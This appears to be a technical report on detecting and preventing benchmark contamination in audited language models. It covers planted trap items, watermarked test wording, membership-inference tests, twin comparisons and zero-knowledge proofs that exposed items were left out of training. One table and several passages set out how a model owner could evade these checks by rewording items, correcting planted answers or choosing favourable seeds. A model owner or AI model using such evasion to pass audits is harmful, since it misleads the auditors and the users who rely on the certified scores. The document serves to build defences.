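In the mixed run, Cheng and colleagues added 5,200 other items to 1,500 from the marked test, for a total of about 1.6 million tokens. They lacked the computing power to try the billions of tokens used in a pretraining run. A trap that appears once in that much text might have no visible effect on a model's answers, since the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained improved only after seeing dozens of copies of a test. But an owner that wants to cheat has good reason to fine-tune directly on the items, as these experiments do.

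### Watermarked test text

The auditor can also hide the random choice in the wording of an item and leave the answer alone. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) introduced a way to detect that one model had trained on another's watermarked text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, apply the idea to test questions:

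1. A language model rewords each question. At every token, a secret key and the two preceding tokens split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, and the rewording model favours green.
2. The tester later feeds the reworded questions to a suspect model and records which token that model considers most likely at each position.
3. The key shows how many of those predictions are green. A model that never saw the questions should pick green about half the time, while one that trained on them should pick it slightly more often.

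The number of green predictions again follows a binomial distribution if the model was not trained on the exposed items, provided the tester counts each combination of context and prediction only once. When there are many predictions, a small excess of green ones is enough to reveal training. In one run, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green, which would happen by chance about once in 10³⁹ trials.

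Sander and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, adding the reworded tests several times. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are sets of school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI. MMLU covers many academic subjects. The table shows the gain in accuracy and the p-value, the chance that an innocent model would show at least as many green predictions:

| Copies in training | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
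|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.3 points, p = 0.001 | +3.1 points, p = 0.06 | +5.1 points, p = 0.000002 |
| 8 | +9.5 points, p = 0.000003 | +9.9 points, p = 0.00003 | +10.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² | +24.9 points, p < 10⁻¹² | +23.5 points, p < 10⁻¹² |

The test therefore gave clear results once exposure had raised a score by about ten points, and less certain results for smaller gains on the smallest test set. Sander and colleagues wrongly describe the p-value as a limit on the probability that the model is innocent. That probability also depends on how common such training is.

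Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, detected a single copy. They reword every item several times, using a different key each time, then publish one version and keep the rest private. They then compare the model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected it finds a text, on the published and private versions. For item i, the difference is

d_i = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions.

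If a model was not trained on the published wording, the differences should average about zero. Rastogi and colleagues check this with a paired t-test, t = d̄/(s/√n), where d̄ is the average difference, s its standard deviation and n the number of items. A strongly negative t suggests that the model was trained on the published wording.

They continued training a billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens in which each of four tests appeared once. The p-values ranged from 0.0007 for MMLU to 0.0000066 for GSM8K. Without watermarks, the comparison still gave p-values between 0.0014 and 0.02, so choosing one of several rewordings at random accounts for part of the detection. The method raised no false alarms on models that had seen none of the tests or on questions held out of the training data. It worked with about 600 items.

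Both methods require a program to reword the test, and rewording can damage the questions. Sander and colleagues found that some questions became incoherent, especially mathematical ones, though a larger rewording model fixed some of these. In an insurance claim, one missing clause could change the right decision, so someone would have to check the reworded claims.

### From one audit cycle to the next

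In a series of confidential audits, the auditor can plant traps in the items it reveals in one cycle and test the next model for them:

1. The auditor draws the phrases and targets from a secret seed and commits to them.
2. The owner commits to model 1. The auditor then sends the real items with the traps mixed in, and the owner proves its score.
3. The owner trains model 2 and commits to it.
4. The auditor opens its commitment to the traps, and the owner proves in zero knowledge how many targets model 2 matches.
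5. The auditor sends fresh items for model 2's score, including new traps for testing model 3.

The owner mustn't learn which items are traps until step 4, by which time model 2 is fixed. Otherwise it could leave them out of model 2's training data. If the owner refuses to supply the proof, that should count as a failure, as with other withdrawals. Each trap works for only one cycle, because opening the commitment reveals it.

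The DyePack test needs only the model's answers, so an ordinary proof of inference is enough to verify it. Watermark tests also use the model's next-token predictions or probabilities. Sander and colleagues note that a model's owner can run their test without sharing the model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the owner ran the test honestly, while revealing only the final statistic. Nobody appears to have tried any of these tests inside a confidential audit.

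Model 1's score should exclude the trap items, because their answers in the key are wrong, but the auditor can't tell the owner which items to exclude. The auditor can instead raise the number of errors it accepts. If it would accept 700 errors on 10,000 real items, it can accept 800 after adding 100 traps, since a good model should disagree with the key on nearly every trap. A model that happened to agree with the key on all 100 traps could make 100 more errors on the real items and still pass, a difference of 1 percentage point, so the auditor should keep traps to a small share of the set.

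Traps with wrong answers may also be easy to spot. If model 1 is right 95% of the time, it will disagree with the key on about 500 real items and 100 trap items. The owner's claims staff could review those 600 and find most of the traps, and the repeated phrases would make the search easier.

### Why the auditor must commit to the traps

The 1/K calculation holds only if the targets are random. An auditor that knew a model chose option A whenever it was unsure could make A the target of every trap, and a model that was never trained on the items might match all ten. An auditor that could name its traps after seeing the model's answers could search the old items for cases where the model happened to share a mistake in the key.

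The auditor therefore has to commit in advance to the traps, the test questions and the number of matches that will count as evidence. It can draw the targets using a joint coin toss like the one for generated items. The traps need a separate seed because they must stay secret until the owner has committed to its next model, whereas the auditor may open the seed for the ordinary items at the end of a cycle.

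### Tracing a leak

If several owners receive the same real items, the auditor can give each a different set of random targets. If insurer B's model matches the targets in insurer A's copy, it probably trained on material from that copy. The auditor has to allow for the extra comparisons. If it checks one model against the targets of 20 insurers, with ten traps each, the chance of five or more accidental matches with at least one insurer is up to about 3.3%. Requiring at least six matches lowers this to 0.3%.

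Owners that compare their copies can identify the traps, because only those items have different answers. Watermarked wording is better protected, since every item differs between copies and so none stands out. Rastogi and colleagues show that a model trained on one version predicts its wording better than that of the other versions, but they don't test tracing.

A match shows whose copy reached the model but not who leaked it, because the auditor's own staff also have access to every copy.

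### What a match and a miss mean

Suppose one in five owners trains on old audit items, the traps catch half of those who do, and the auditor flags an owner after five matches out of ten, with a false-accusation rate of 0.16%. All of these figures except the false-accusation rate are invented. Of 1,000 owners, 200 train on the items and 100 of them are flagged, along with one or two of the 800 innocent owners. There is therefore about a 99% chance that a flagged owner's model trained on exposed items. But 100 of the roughly 900 owners who aren't flagged trained on them too, so a negative result lowers the probability of training only from 20% to 11%.

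Even a convincing match doesn't show that the owner cheated deliberately, because the items may have reached the model through a contractor's data. It also doesn't show how much the model's score rose. If the next audit uses only fresh items, having trained on the old ones may not raise the score at all.

Owners have several ways to avoid a match. No study has compared the three kinds of mark side by side, but their designs suggest how likely each is to reveal an owner:

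| What the owner does | Canary string | Traps with wrong answers | Watermarked wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the items as received | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Deletes the canary string first | No | Likely | Likely |
| Replaces wrong answers with right ones | Possible | No | Likely |
| Rewords the questions | Unlikely | Only if the phrases survive | Less likely |
| Trains the model only to predict the answers | Unlikely | Likely | No |

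An auditor can combine the marks, but an owner that rewords the questions and corrects the answers may escape all three. Yang and colleagues' experiment with reworded tests showed that rewording doesn't necessarily remove the benefit of training on the items. The auditor would then have to use tests that need no planted marks, or require a proof about the training data.

### The harm of publishing wrong answers

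Trap items contain false information, which a model trained on them may repeat. In the DyePack experiments, accuracy on the genuine questions still rose after training, so the traps didn't stop the models from learning the right answers. But Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether the planted answers spread to similar questions without the phrases. If a trap marks a valid claim as one to deny, and the insurer's next model learns this, a customer with a similar claim could lose money. Others may also use the published items for research or training without knowing that some answers are wrong.

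The auditor can limit the damage by using phrases that real claims never contain and publishing a list of the traps once it has tested for them. It could also avoid wrong answers altogether by using questions with several equally acceptable answers and picking one at random as the key, such as the order in which a decision lists two valid reasons. Each key has only a few possible values, so a model could match it by chance and the auditor needs more of these items. But nobody learns anything false, and the owner's staff can't spot the traps by looking for errors.

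## Can training on exposed items be detected without planted traps?

An auditor can sometimes detect training on exposed items without planted traps. If it has held back some of its items, it can test whether a model does better on the ones its owner saw. If it chose the held-back items at random, it can also calculate how often this test would implicate an innocent owner. Other methods are less reliable. Searches of the training data have missed most reworded copies, and tests based on the probabilities a model gives to text have done little better than chance on single items.

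What each method needs determines whether it can work on a committed model with hidden weights:

| Method | What it needs | Can the owner prove the result in zero knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Text-overlap search | The training data | Only with a further proof that the model trained on that data and nothing else |
| Membership inference | The probabilities the model gives to an item's text | Yes, revealing only a summary |
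| Order test | The same, for many orderings of the items | Yes, but at a much higher cost |
| Comparison with fresh twins | The model's answers | Yes, with two ordinary accuracy proofs |

These answers follow from what each method computes. Nobody appears to have run any of these detectors inside a zero-knowledge proof.

### Searching the training data

A text-overlap search looks for runs of words that a training document shares with a test item. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, describes a current version in which the developers indexed the eight-word sequences in 208 benchmarks and searched every training document for them. Rare phrases counted for more than common ones, and short items had to match more closely than long ones. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched. The developers removed matching documents only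 for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results.

Even 0.026% of a collection of 10 million documents is 2,600 documents, enough to include every item in a 1,000-item audit.

Reworded copies are much harder to find. To look for them in Olmo 3's training data, Spiesberger and colleagues turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and found the closest matches to each test item. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the matching text would be enough to solve the item. The best single standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates they found of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. All the standard filters together removed 10.9% of these and 0.6% of the duplicates from MBPP. Olmo 3's developers had missed even exact copies, and their reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark.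 The developers have since corrected this.

Searching by meaning produces false alarms too. On pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues labelled by hand, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At that rate, an item with 100 candidate matches and no true duplicate could get five or six false matches. The team therefore had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs.

A true duplicate doesn't prove a leak either. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate in Olmo 3's data, but MBPP consists of basic exercises that programmers often write, such as flattening a nested list. Insurance claims also resemble one another. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes the same difficulty in cybersecurity, where texts are so alike that a search by meaning can overstate contamination. The model's developers raised the similarity threshold and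 had a language model check some of the matches.

### Reading the model's probabilities

Membership inference tries to establish whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest version computes the model's loss on the text:

ℓ(x) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)), summed over t from 1 to T,

where x_t is the t-th token and T is the number of tokens. A low loss means that the model finds the text predictable, perhaps because it trained on it. But some texts are predictable to any model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced a stronger test called LiRA, which assesses whether the loss is more typical of models trained with the text or without it. LiRA needs reference models for this comparison, and training them is expensive.

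Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, where guessing gives 0.5. Carlini and colleagues argue that average accuracy is a poor measure, and that researchers should report how many training texts a detector catches when it wrongly flags at most 0.1% of unseen ones. That measure is closer to what an auditor needs before accusing anyone.

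Some early results looked good only because of how researchers chose the unseen texts. A benchmark called WikiMIA compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, recount that a simple classifier based on word counts could separate the two groups without using a language model. It caught 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones.

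Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from the Pythia models, whose training data and training order are public. They took a model partway through training and compared text it had already seen with text scheduled for later. A random shuffle had set the order, so the two groups were alike. They tried six detectors on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5.

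Those models had seen each text about once. LiRA does better with many reference models, but *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports AUCs below 0.7 for all model sizes under typical training. Detection improved when models trained on the data more than once, so an owner that trains repeatedly on audit items should be easier to catch.

Weak evidence about individual items can also add up. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 exposed items and 1,000 comparable unseen ones, and the detector's AUC is 0.55. If the model had trained on neither group, the standard error would be about 0.013, so 0.55 is almost four standard errors above chance. The auditor could be fairly sure that exposure had affected the model, even if they couldn't tell whether it had trained on any particular item.

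### Contamination from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers instead of training it to imitate a text, so it can raise a score without making the item's text more predictable. Tao, Wang and colleagues tested detectors on this kind of exposure in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025). They added half the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions to a reinforcement-learning set of about 46,000 problems, and ran similar experiments with two kinds of logic puzzle. For two 7-billion-parameter models, five existing detectors had average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.59.

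Their own detector, Self-Critique, has the model solve a problem, shows it that solution and asks for a different one. It then compares how uncertain the model was at each token of the two answers. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model to one line of reasoning, so similar patterns of uncertainty suggest that the model trained on the problem. Self-Critique's average AUC was 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on the other.

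This is an improvement, but the evidence is thin. Each AIME test compared only 15 exposed problems with 15 clean ones, so the standard error of the AUC is about 0.11, and the best AIME result, 0.72, is only about two standard errors above chance. In a confidential audit, the owner would also have to prove two long answers for every item, along with the token probabilities.

### Testing for a remembered order

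*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses the order in which a benchmark lists its items. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the benchmark should find every order about equally likely. A model that has read the file may prefer the published order. In a simple version of the test, the auditor shuffles the items many times and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles).

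The method worked on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, using test sets of 1,000 items that appeared only a few times in the training data. Applied to four popular models, it found little evidence of widespread contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the test to open 7-billion-parameter models and flagged all but one as contaminated at the 0.001 significance level.

Those results may reflect real exposure, but the calculation fails if a file groups similar items together, because even a model that never trained on the file may then assign a higher probability to the published order. An auditor can avoid this by putting the items in random order before sending them. The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. Reaching p = 0.001 takes at least 999 shuffles, so with 1,000 items the owner would have to prove about a million item-length computations.

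### Why the auditor needs a random comparison

To accuse a model's owner of training on test items, an auditor has to know how likely the same result would be if the model had not trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary membership inference can't provide this probability for commercial models. Measuring it directly would mean retraining the model without the items. Researchers instead use other texts the model hasn't seen, but newer articles cover different events, and unpublished drafts may differ in quality from the final version.

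Publishing a text also affects other texts. Zhang and colleagues imagine J.K. Rowling picking the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also contains Leo Osborne. "Harry Potter" would still be more familiar than "Leo Osborne" to a model that never trained on the books, because its training data would include reviews and news about him.

The calculation does work if someone picks the exposed text at random from a set of N alternatives and the choice can affect the model only through training on that text. If the model wasn't trained on it, the chance that the text ranks among the k alternatives most familiar to the model is at most k/N. The traps and watermarks in the previous section rely on the same principle.

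Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, claim to limit the expected share of flagged items that were not in the training data. If Zhang and colleagues are right, this guarantee still depends on finding suitable unseen texts for comparison. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, report that detectors often flag close neighbours of training examples, so an insurer accused of training on a patient's February claim could reply that it had trained only on that patient's similar January claim.

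People who suspect that a model was trained on their writing can rarely meet the random selection requirement, but an auditor can because it draws the test items itself.

### Comparing exposed items with fresh twins

A twin is a fresh item that is comparable to an exposed one. The auditor can create 1,000 exposed items and 1,000 twins like this:

1. It draws 2,000 items from the audit distribution, picks half at random to use in the current audit, and commits to both lists.
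2. It sends the chosen half to the owner and keeps the other half secret.
3. The owner trains its next model and commits to it.
4. The auditor sends both halves, and the owner proves how many items the new model gets right in each.

Suppose the model gets 92% of the exposed items right and 88% of the twins. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.92 × 0.08/1,000 + 0.88 × 0.12/1,000) ≈ 0.0134,

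or about 1.3 percentage points. The gap of 4 points is therefore z ≈ 3 standard errors. If exposure had no effect, a gap at least this large in favour of the exposed items would occur about once in 700 audits. As with traps, an auditor that tests many owners needs a stricter limit.

Even extensive training on exposed items may produce only a small gap between a model's scores on exposed and fresh items. A model that is right on 88% of fresh items would score 92% on the exposed ones if it had memorised a third of them. A model that is already 99% accurate would gain only 1 point from memorising all of them. Detecting a 1-point gap at three standard errors would take about 16,000 items of each kind if accuracy is near 90%.

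The random split makes the two halves equally hard on average, and the standard error allows for chance differences in any one draw. If the auditor writes the twins later, they may be systematically harder or easier, which the standard error doesn't allow for. Twins that are 2 points harder would account for half the gap, and the remaining 2 points would be only 1.5 standard errors.

### GSM1k and its successors

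The best-known comparison of this kind is GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new school mathematics problems that Scale AI released in 2024 and designed to match GSM8K. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that the two sets were matched on the share of people who solve a problem, the number of steps and the size of the answer. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The gap tended to be larger for models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability, while leading models showed little or no gap.

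Contamination would explain this pattern, but GSM1k might also be harder in some way that the matching missed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the results as evidence of exposure in particular model families, not as proof that contamination caused the gaps. *Excess Separability* proposes checking whether a simple classifier can tell the two sets apart. If it can't, the sets are probably well matched on the features the classifier examined, though the problems could still differ in difficulty.

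*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models on GSM8K problems that language models had rewritten with a different story, such as a spreading rumour instead of a spreading plague, but the same numbers and answer. All 14 models scored 2.6 to 6.8 points lower on the rewritten problems. Simple paraphrases changed scores much less, from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 1.0.

These gaps don't measure memorisation alone, because Singh and colleagues filtered out some easy problems. When three reference models all solved or all failed a rewritten problem, the researchers kept it only if its wording was neither too close to the original nor too far from it. This tends to leave harder problems. An auditor who filtered only the rewritten problems in this way could create a gap even if the owner had not trained the model on the originals.

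The larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic, described earlier, had a similar effect. The prompt format also matters. Długosz and colleagues tried four other formats on the eight models whose scores had changed significantly, and five of those models showed no significant change with any of the four.

### Exposure that twins miss

A twin comparison detects only how much more training helps on the exposed items than on their twins. If training also helps on the twins, the gap understates the total effect. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, training raised Olmo 3's score about equally on seen and unseen puzzles, so a twin comparison would not have detected it.

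Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, found the same problem with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They fine-tuned a Mistral model on leaked items, each repeated three times, along with ordinary training data:

| Relation between leaked and test items | TruthfulQA, clean model | TruthfulQA, exposed model | MMLU, clean model | MMLU, exposed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
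| Same items | 28.7% | 97.6% | 45.1% | 89.2% |
| Same meaning, different wording | 24.9% | 97.1% | 43.4% | 87.5% |
| Other items from the same benchmark | 26.9% | 86.1% | 40.6% | 47.5% |

On MMLU, other items from the benchmark would have worked well as twins, because exposure raised the model's score on them by only 7 points. On TruthfulQA, exposure raised the model's score on the leaked items by 69 points, but that score was only 11.5 points higher than its score on the other items.

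The table also shows why an auditor shouldn't make twins by rewording exposed items. The exposed model did almost as well on the reworded items as on the originals, so comparing the two would have shown almost no gap. An auditor can't count on rewording to remove the benefit of exposure, although it did in the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained from scratch.

Chai and colleagues also warn against using a detector to remove leaked items and then scoring the model on the rest. Suppose half of 1,000 items have leaked, and a detector removes 60% of those without discarding any clean ones. Of the 700 items that remain, 200 are leaked. A model that gets 80% of fresh items right and all the leaked ones would score about 86%.

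### What developers disclose

Developers could say how they checked for contamination, but few do so in detail. The August 2026 review by Angulo and colleagues, mentioned earlier, followed methods they had registered in advance. Of its 41 documents, 21 came from seven organisations and the other 20 were evaluation papers. The coders examined only the first capability score in the main text of each, so the results reflect typical reporting, not the best a document contained. For the 38 documents in the final count, the shares were as follows:

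| Route of contamination | Control fully described | Control at least mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired (21 documents to which it applied) | 5% | 38% |

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, disclosed the least. Angulo and colleagues attribute this to the cards' format, since one card may cover dozens of evaluations in limited space.

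The coders' low agreement makes the exact percentages uncertain, but it is still fairly clear that full descriptions are rare. An author who had not coded any documents had to settle 98 of the 280 answers for the 35 documents that both coders included. On direct contamination, the coders gave the same answer for 69% of the documents in the main comparison, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.33 out of 1.

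Fuller disclosure would help an auditor decide what to investigate. It wouldn't settle whether a model had trained on the exposed items, because outsiders can't verify the developers' statements without the training data.

### What a detector's verdict can justify

A positive verdict is usually a reason to run another audit on fresh items, not to refuse an accuracy certificate. The certificate is about accuracy, and a model trained on old audit items may still be accurate. In the worked example, the twins were still fresh when the owner committed to its model, so 88% is a sound estimate of its accuracy and the auditor should ignore the 92%. The model passes if the acceptance threshold is 85% and fails if it is 90%, whatever caused the gap between the two scores.

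A false alarm also harms the owner much less if it leads to another audit than if it leads to a refused certificate. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of innocent owners and a repeat audit takes 10,000 items. Repeating the audit after each false alarm would use an average of 500 extra items per innocent owner. Refusing certificates instead would deny one to 1 in 20 innocent owners.

An auditor can be justified in refusing a certificate if the owner promised not to train on audit items and the certificate would state that the promise was kept. The auditor needs a test with a known rate of false accusations, such as a random split or planted traps, and must set the threshold in advance. A membership score without a random comparison isn't enough. The promise should also define what counts as training on the items, because a gap could arise if the insurer's staff read the exposed claims and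 wrote similar training examples.

A negative result doesn't show that exposed items are safe to reuse. The test may be too small to detect the effect, exposure may have raised the twins' scores as well, and a determined owner can evade any of these detectors.

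## Can an owner prove that exposed items were left out of training?

An owner can prove that a small model's training data contain no exact copy of an exposed item. Reworded copies are much harder to rule out. For large language models, the best-supported proofs so far cover single fine-tuning steps, not whole training runs.

The claim has two parts, and the owner has to prove both about the same data:

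1. The committed weights result from running a stated training procedure on the committed data.
2. The committed data contain none of the exposed items.

The insurer needs a proof of training to show that the model was trained on the committed set of claims, and a non-membership proof to show that the exposed items are not in that set. Without the proof of training, the insurer could commit to a clean set of claims and train on a different one. If the insurer gave only the proof of training, the auditor would not know what was in the data.

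Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, proves a committed model's score but not how the model was trained, despite its name. They left out the training process because they consider it impractical, with current techniques, to prove every weight update of a large language model.

### How a proof of training works

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, gives the formal definition of a proof of training. The auditor sees commitments to the model and the data, and the training algorithm's settings, such as the number of steps, but does not see the model or the data themselves.

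Most training repeats one step many times. The computer runs the model on a small batch of records, works out how changing each weight would change the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) present ZkAudit, which proves these steps one batch at a time:

1. The owner commits to every training record and publishes the commitments.
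2. A public source of random bits determines the order in which training uses the records.
3. For each batch, the owner proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and the records in the batch.
4. The owner publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor names a function of the data and weights. The owner publishes the function's output and proves that it is correct.

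In an exclusion audit, the function in step 5 would check whether any exposed item is among the records.

Proving one update on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds for MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, depending on the numerical precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The owner also has to train in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of decimal places, because proof systems handle floating-point numbers badly. This lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets.

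Garg and colleagues proved a complete training run, but the model was logistic regression, a simple model that weighs a record's features to make a yes-or-no decision. They used 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Training took about one second and the proof about 70 minutes, not counting a preparatory phase they did not time. About an hour of the 70 minutes was spent checking the data. The owner can reuse these checks when proving other properties of the same dataset or training another model on it.

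With one proof per batch, a long training run produces many proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having each new proof also confirm that the previous one was valid. The auditor then checks only the last proof, which takes 130 milliseconds however long the training was. The owner still has to prove every step. For a 10-million-parameter version of the image classifier VGG-11, proving each batch of 16 images took 15 minutes, so a single pass through 50,000 images would take about 33 days.

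*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) compares the main systems. The largest training proof it lists is VeriLoRA (2026), which covers one fine-tuning step on OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters. That step uses LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

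| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | A whole run | About 70 minutes | Under 350 MB |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 | One update on one image | 48 to 328 seconds | 9 KB |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | One batch of 16 images | 15 minutes | 1.63 MB for any number of batches |
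| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B, 13 billion parameters | One LoRA step | About 250 seconds | Not reported in the comparison |

At 250 seconds per step, a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take about 29 days to prove on one processor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove whole LoRA runs at 17 to 31 seconds per step and to combine the results into one proof of 4 to 6 MB. The paper is a preprint, so an auditor should want independent confirmation before relying on it.

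### Proving the result instead of the steps

Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, avoid proving the steps at all. Their method applies to models with a single best set of weights for given data. The owner proves that its weights w are close to the best weights w*, using the bound

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ.

L is the training loss, and its gradient ∇L(w) measures how steeply the loss changes at w. The constant λ sets the strength of a standard penalty on large weights. The gradient is zero at w*, so a small gradient shows that w is close to w*, even though nobody has computed w* exactly. The owner only has to prove the size of the gradient, so the work doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Compared with step-by-step proofs, the computation to be proved was up to 246 times smaller for one kind of proof system and up to 5 times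 smaller for another.

If the committed data are clean and the distance is tiny, the weights are almost exactly the ones that those data determine. Any training on exposed claims can then have had almost no effect on the final weights, though this proof doesn't show that the insurer never trained on them. For an exclusion audit, this may be more useful than a record of every step. However, the method requires a strongly convex loss function, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl, and the ordinary training loss of a large language model doesn't have this shape. Tan and colleagues tested the method on two types of simple classifier, logistic regression and support vector machines.

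Their other reason for avoiding step-by-step proofs is that an owner can cheat by choosing the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the records. Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 models on the same data with different seeds, each of which would come with a valid proof of training. They found that an owner choosing among these models could push up to 13.4% of confident predictions towards the opposite answer.

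In a repeated audit, the insurer could use this freedom to raise its score on exposed items without training on any of them. Suppose it trains 1,000 models on clean data, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and keeps the one that does best on 1,000 exposed claims. If the models' mistakes were independent, the best would score about 93%. Models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

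ZkAudit limits this trick by using public randomness to order the records. It can also derive the order from the data commitment, which requires no outside source. Tan and colleagues warn that in schemes that derive the order this way, the owner can keep making new commitments to the same data until it gets an order it likes.

### Proving that an item is absent

Suppose the insurer trained on eight claims. It computes a hash of each, which in practice has 256 bits but here is a two-digit number. It then sorts the hashes:

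07, 15, 22, 38, 41, 59, 73, 90

Next it hashes neighbouring entries in pairs and repeats this on the results, which gives four values, then two, then one. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The last value is the root, and publishing it commits the insurer to the whole list.

Now the auditor asks about an exposed claim with the hash 47:

1. The insurer reveals the fifth and sixth entries, 41 and 59.
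2. For each entry, it supplies the three other hashes that the auditor needs to recompute the root.
3. The auditor checks that both calculations give the published root. The left and right turns on the way up also confirm that the entries are fifth and sixth.
4. Since 47 is between 41 and 59, and there is no entry between the fifth and the sixth, 47 is not in the list.

This works only if the list is sorted. Otherwise, the insurer could put 47 at the start of the list and still show that 41 and 59 are neighbours. So the insurer has to prove once, in zero knowledge, that every entry is larger than the one before. A dummy entry at each end ensures that hashes that would come first or last also have two neighbours.

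With 10 million training records, each path to the root has 24 hashes, and the two paths together take up about 1.5 KB. Proofs for 1,000 exposed items would take up about 1.5 MB.

Each answer also reveals the hashes of two training records. An auditor who suspected that a customer's claim was in the data could hash that claim and look for a match. A zero-knowledge set, which Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Joe Kilian devised, prevents this by letting an owner prove that an item is or isn't in a committed set without revealing anything about the other items.

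The construction starts from an imaginary tree with a place for every possible hash. The full tree would be far too large to build, so the owner builds only the branches that lead to its actual records and the points where empty branches begin. The commitments along the branches to records are binding, but those at the start of empty branches have a trapdoor, a secret number that lets the owner open them to any value.

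To prove that an item is absent, the owner follows the path towards the item's place until the path reaches an empty branch. The owner then uses the trapdoor to make up the rest of the path, ending in a zero, which marks the place as empty. The owner can't do this for a record in the set, because every commitment on the path to that record is binding. The auditor can't tell which part of the path the owner made up, so it doesn't learn where the neighbouring records are.

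### Tying the two proofs together

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, combines zero-knowledge sets with a proof of training. In its example, a bank suspects a finance company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its records in a zero-knowledge set. The company commits to its training data and proves that it trained correctly, and the auditor checks each training record against the bank's set. In tests on credit-card data, the check flagged every record that came from the bank and no others. The models were linear and logistic regressions, and the experiments used at most 256 records with 23 features.

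Each membership check added 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds. If absence proofs cost about the same, the total depends heavily on who commits to the set:

| Committed set | Checks needed | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's 1,000 exposed items | One for each of 10 million training records | 12.5 hours | 200 GB |
| The owner's 10 million training records | One for each of 1,000 exposed items | 4.5 seconds | 20 MB |

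The second arrangement uses a lot of memory. Sharma estimates that the tree needs about 20 KB per record, which is roughly 200 GB here.

The insurer also has to prove that every record it trained on is in the set it committed to. Otherwise, it could commit to an empty set and truthfully prove that every exposed claim is absent from it.

In Sharma's protocol, the company commits to its data twice, column by column for the proof of training and row by row for the membership checks, but nothing forces the two commitments to contain the same data. A dishonest company could train on stolen records and submit clean ones for checking. Sharma states that the protocol assumes the two versions match, and makes closing this gap the first priority for future work. ZkAudit avoids the gap by running the audit function on the same committed data that it used in the proof of training.

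### What exact matching misses

Changing a single character changes the whole hash. If the insurer adds a space to an exposed claim, the altered claim counts as a different record, and the insurer can truthfully prove that the original is absent. The owner could be required to standardise spaces, capital letters and dates before hashing, but a reworded or translated claim would still go undetected. This matters because, in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on rewritten puzzles helped about as much as fine-tuning on the originals.

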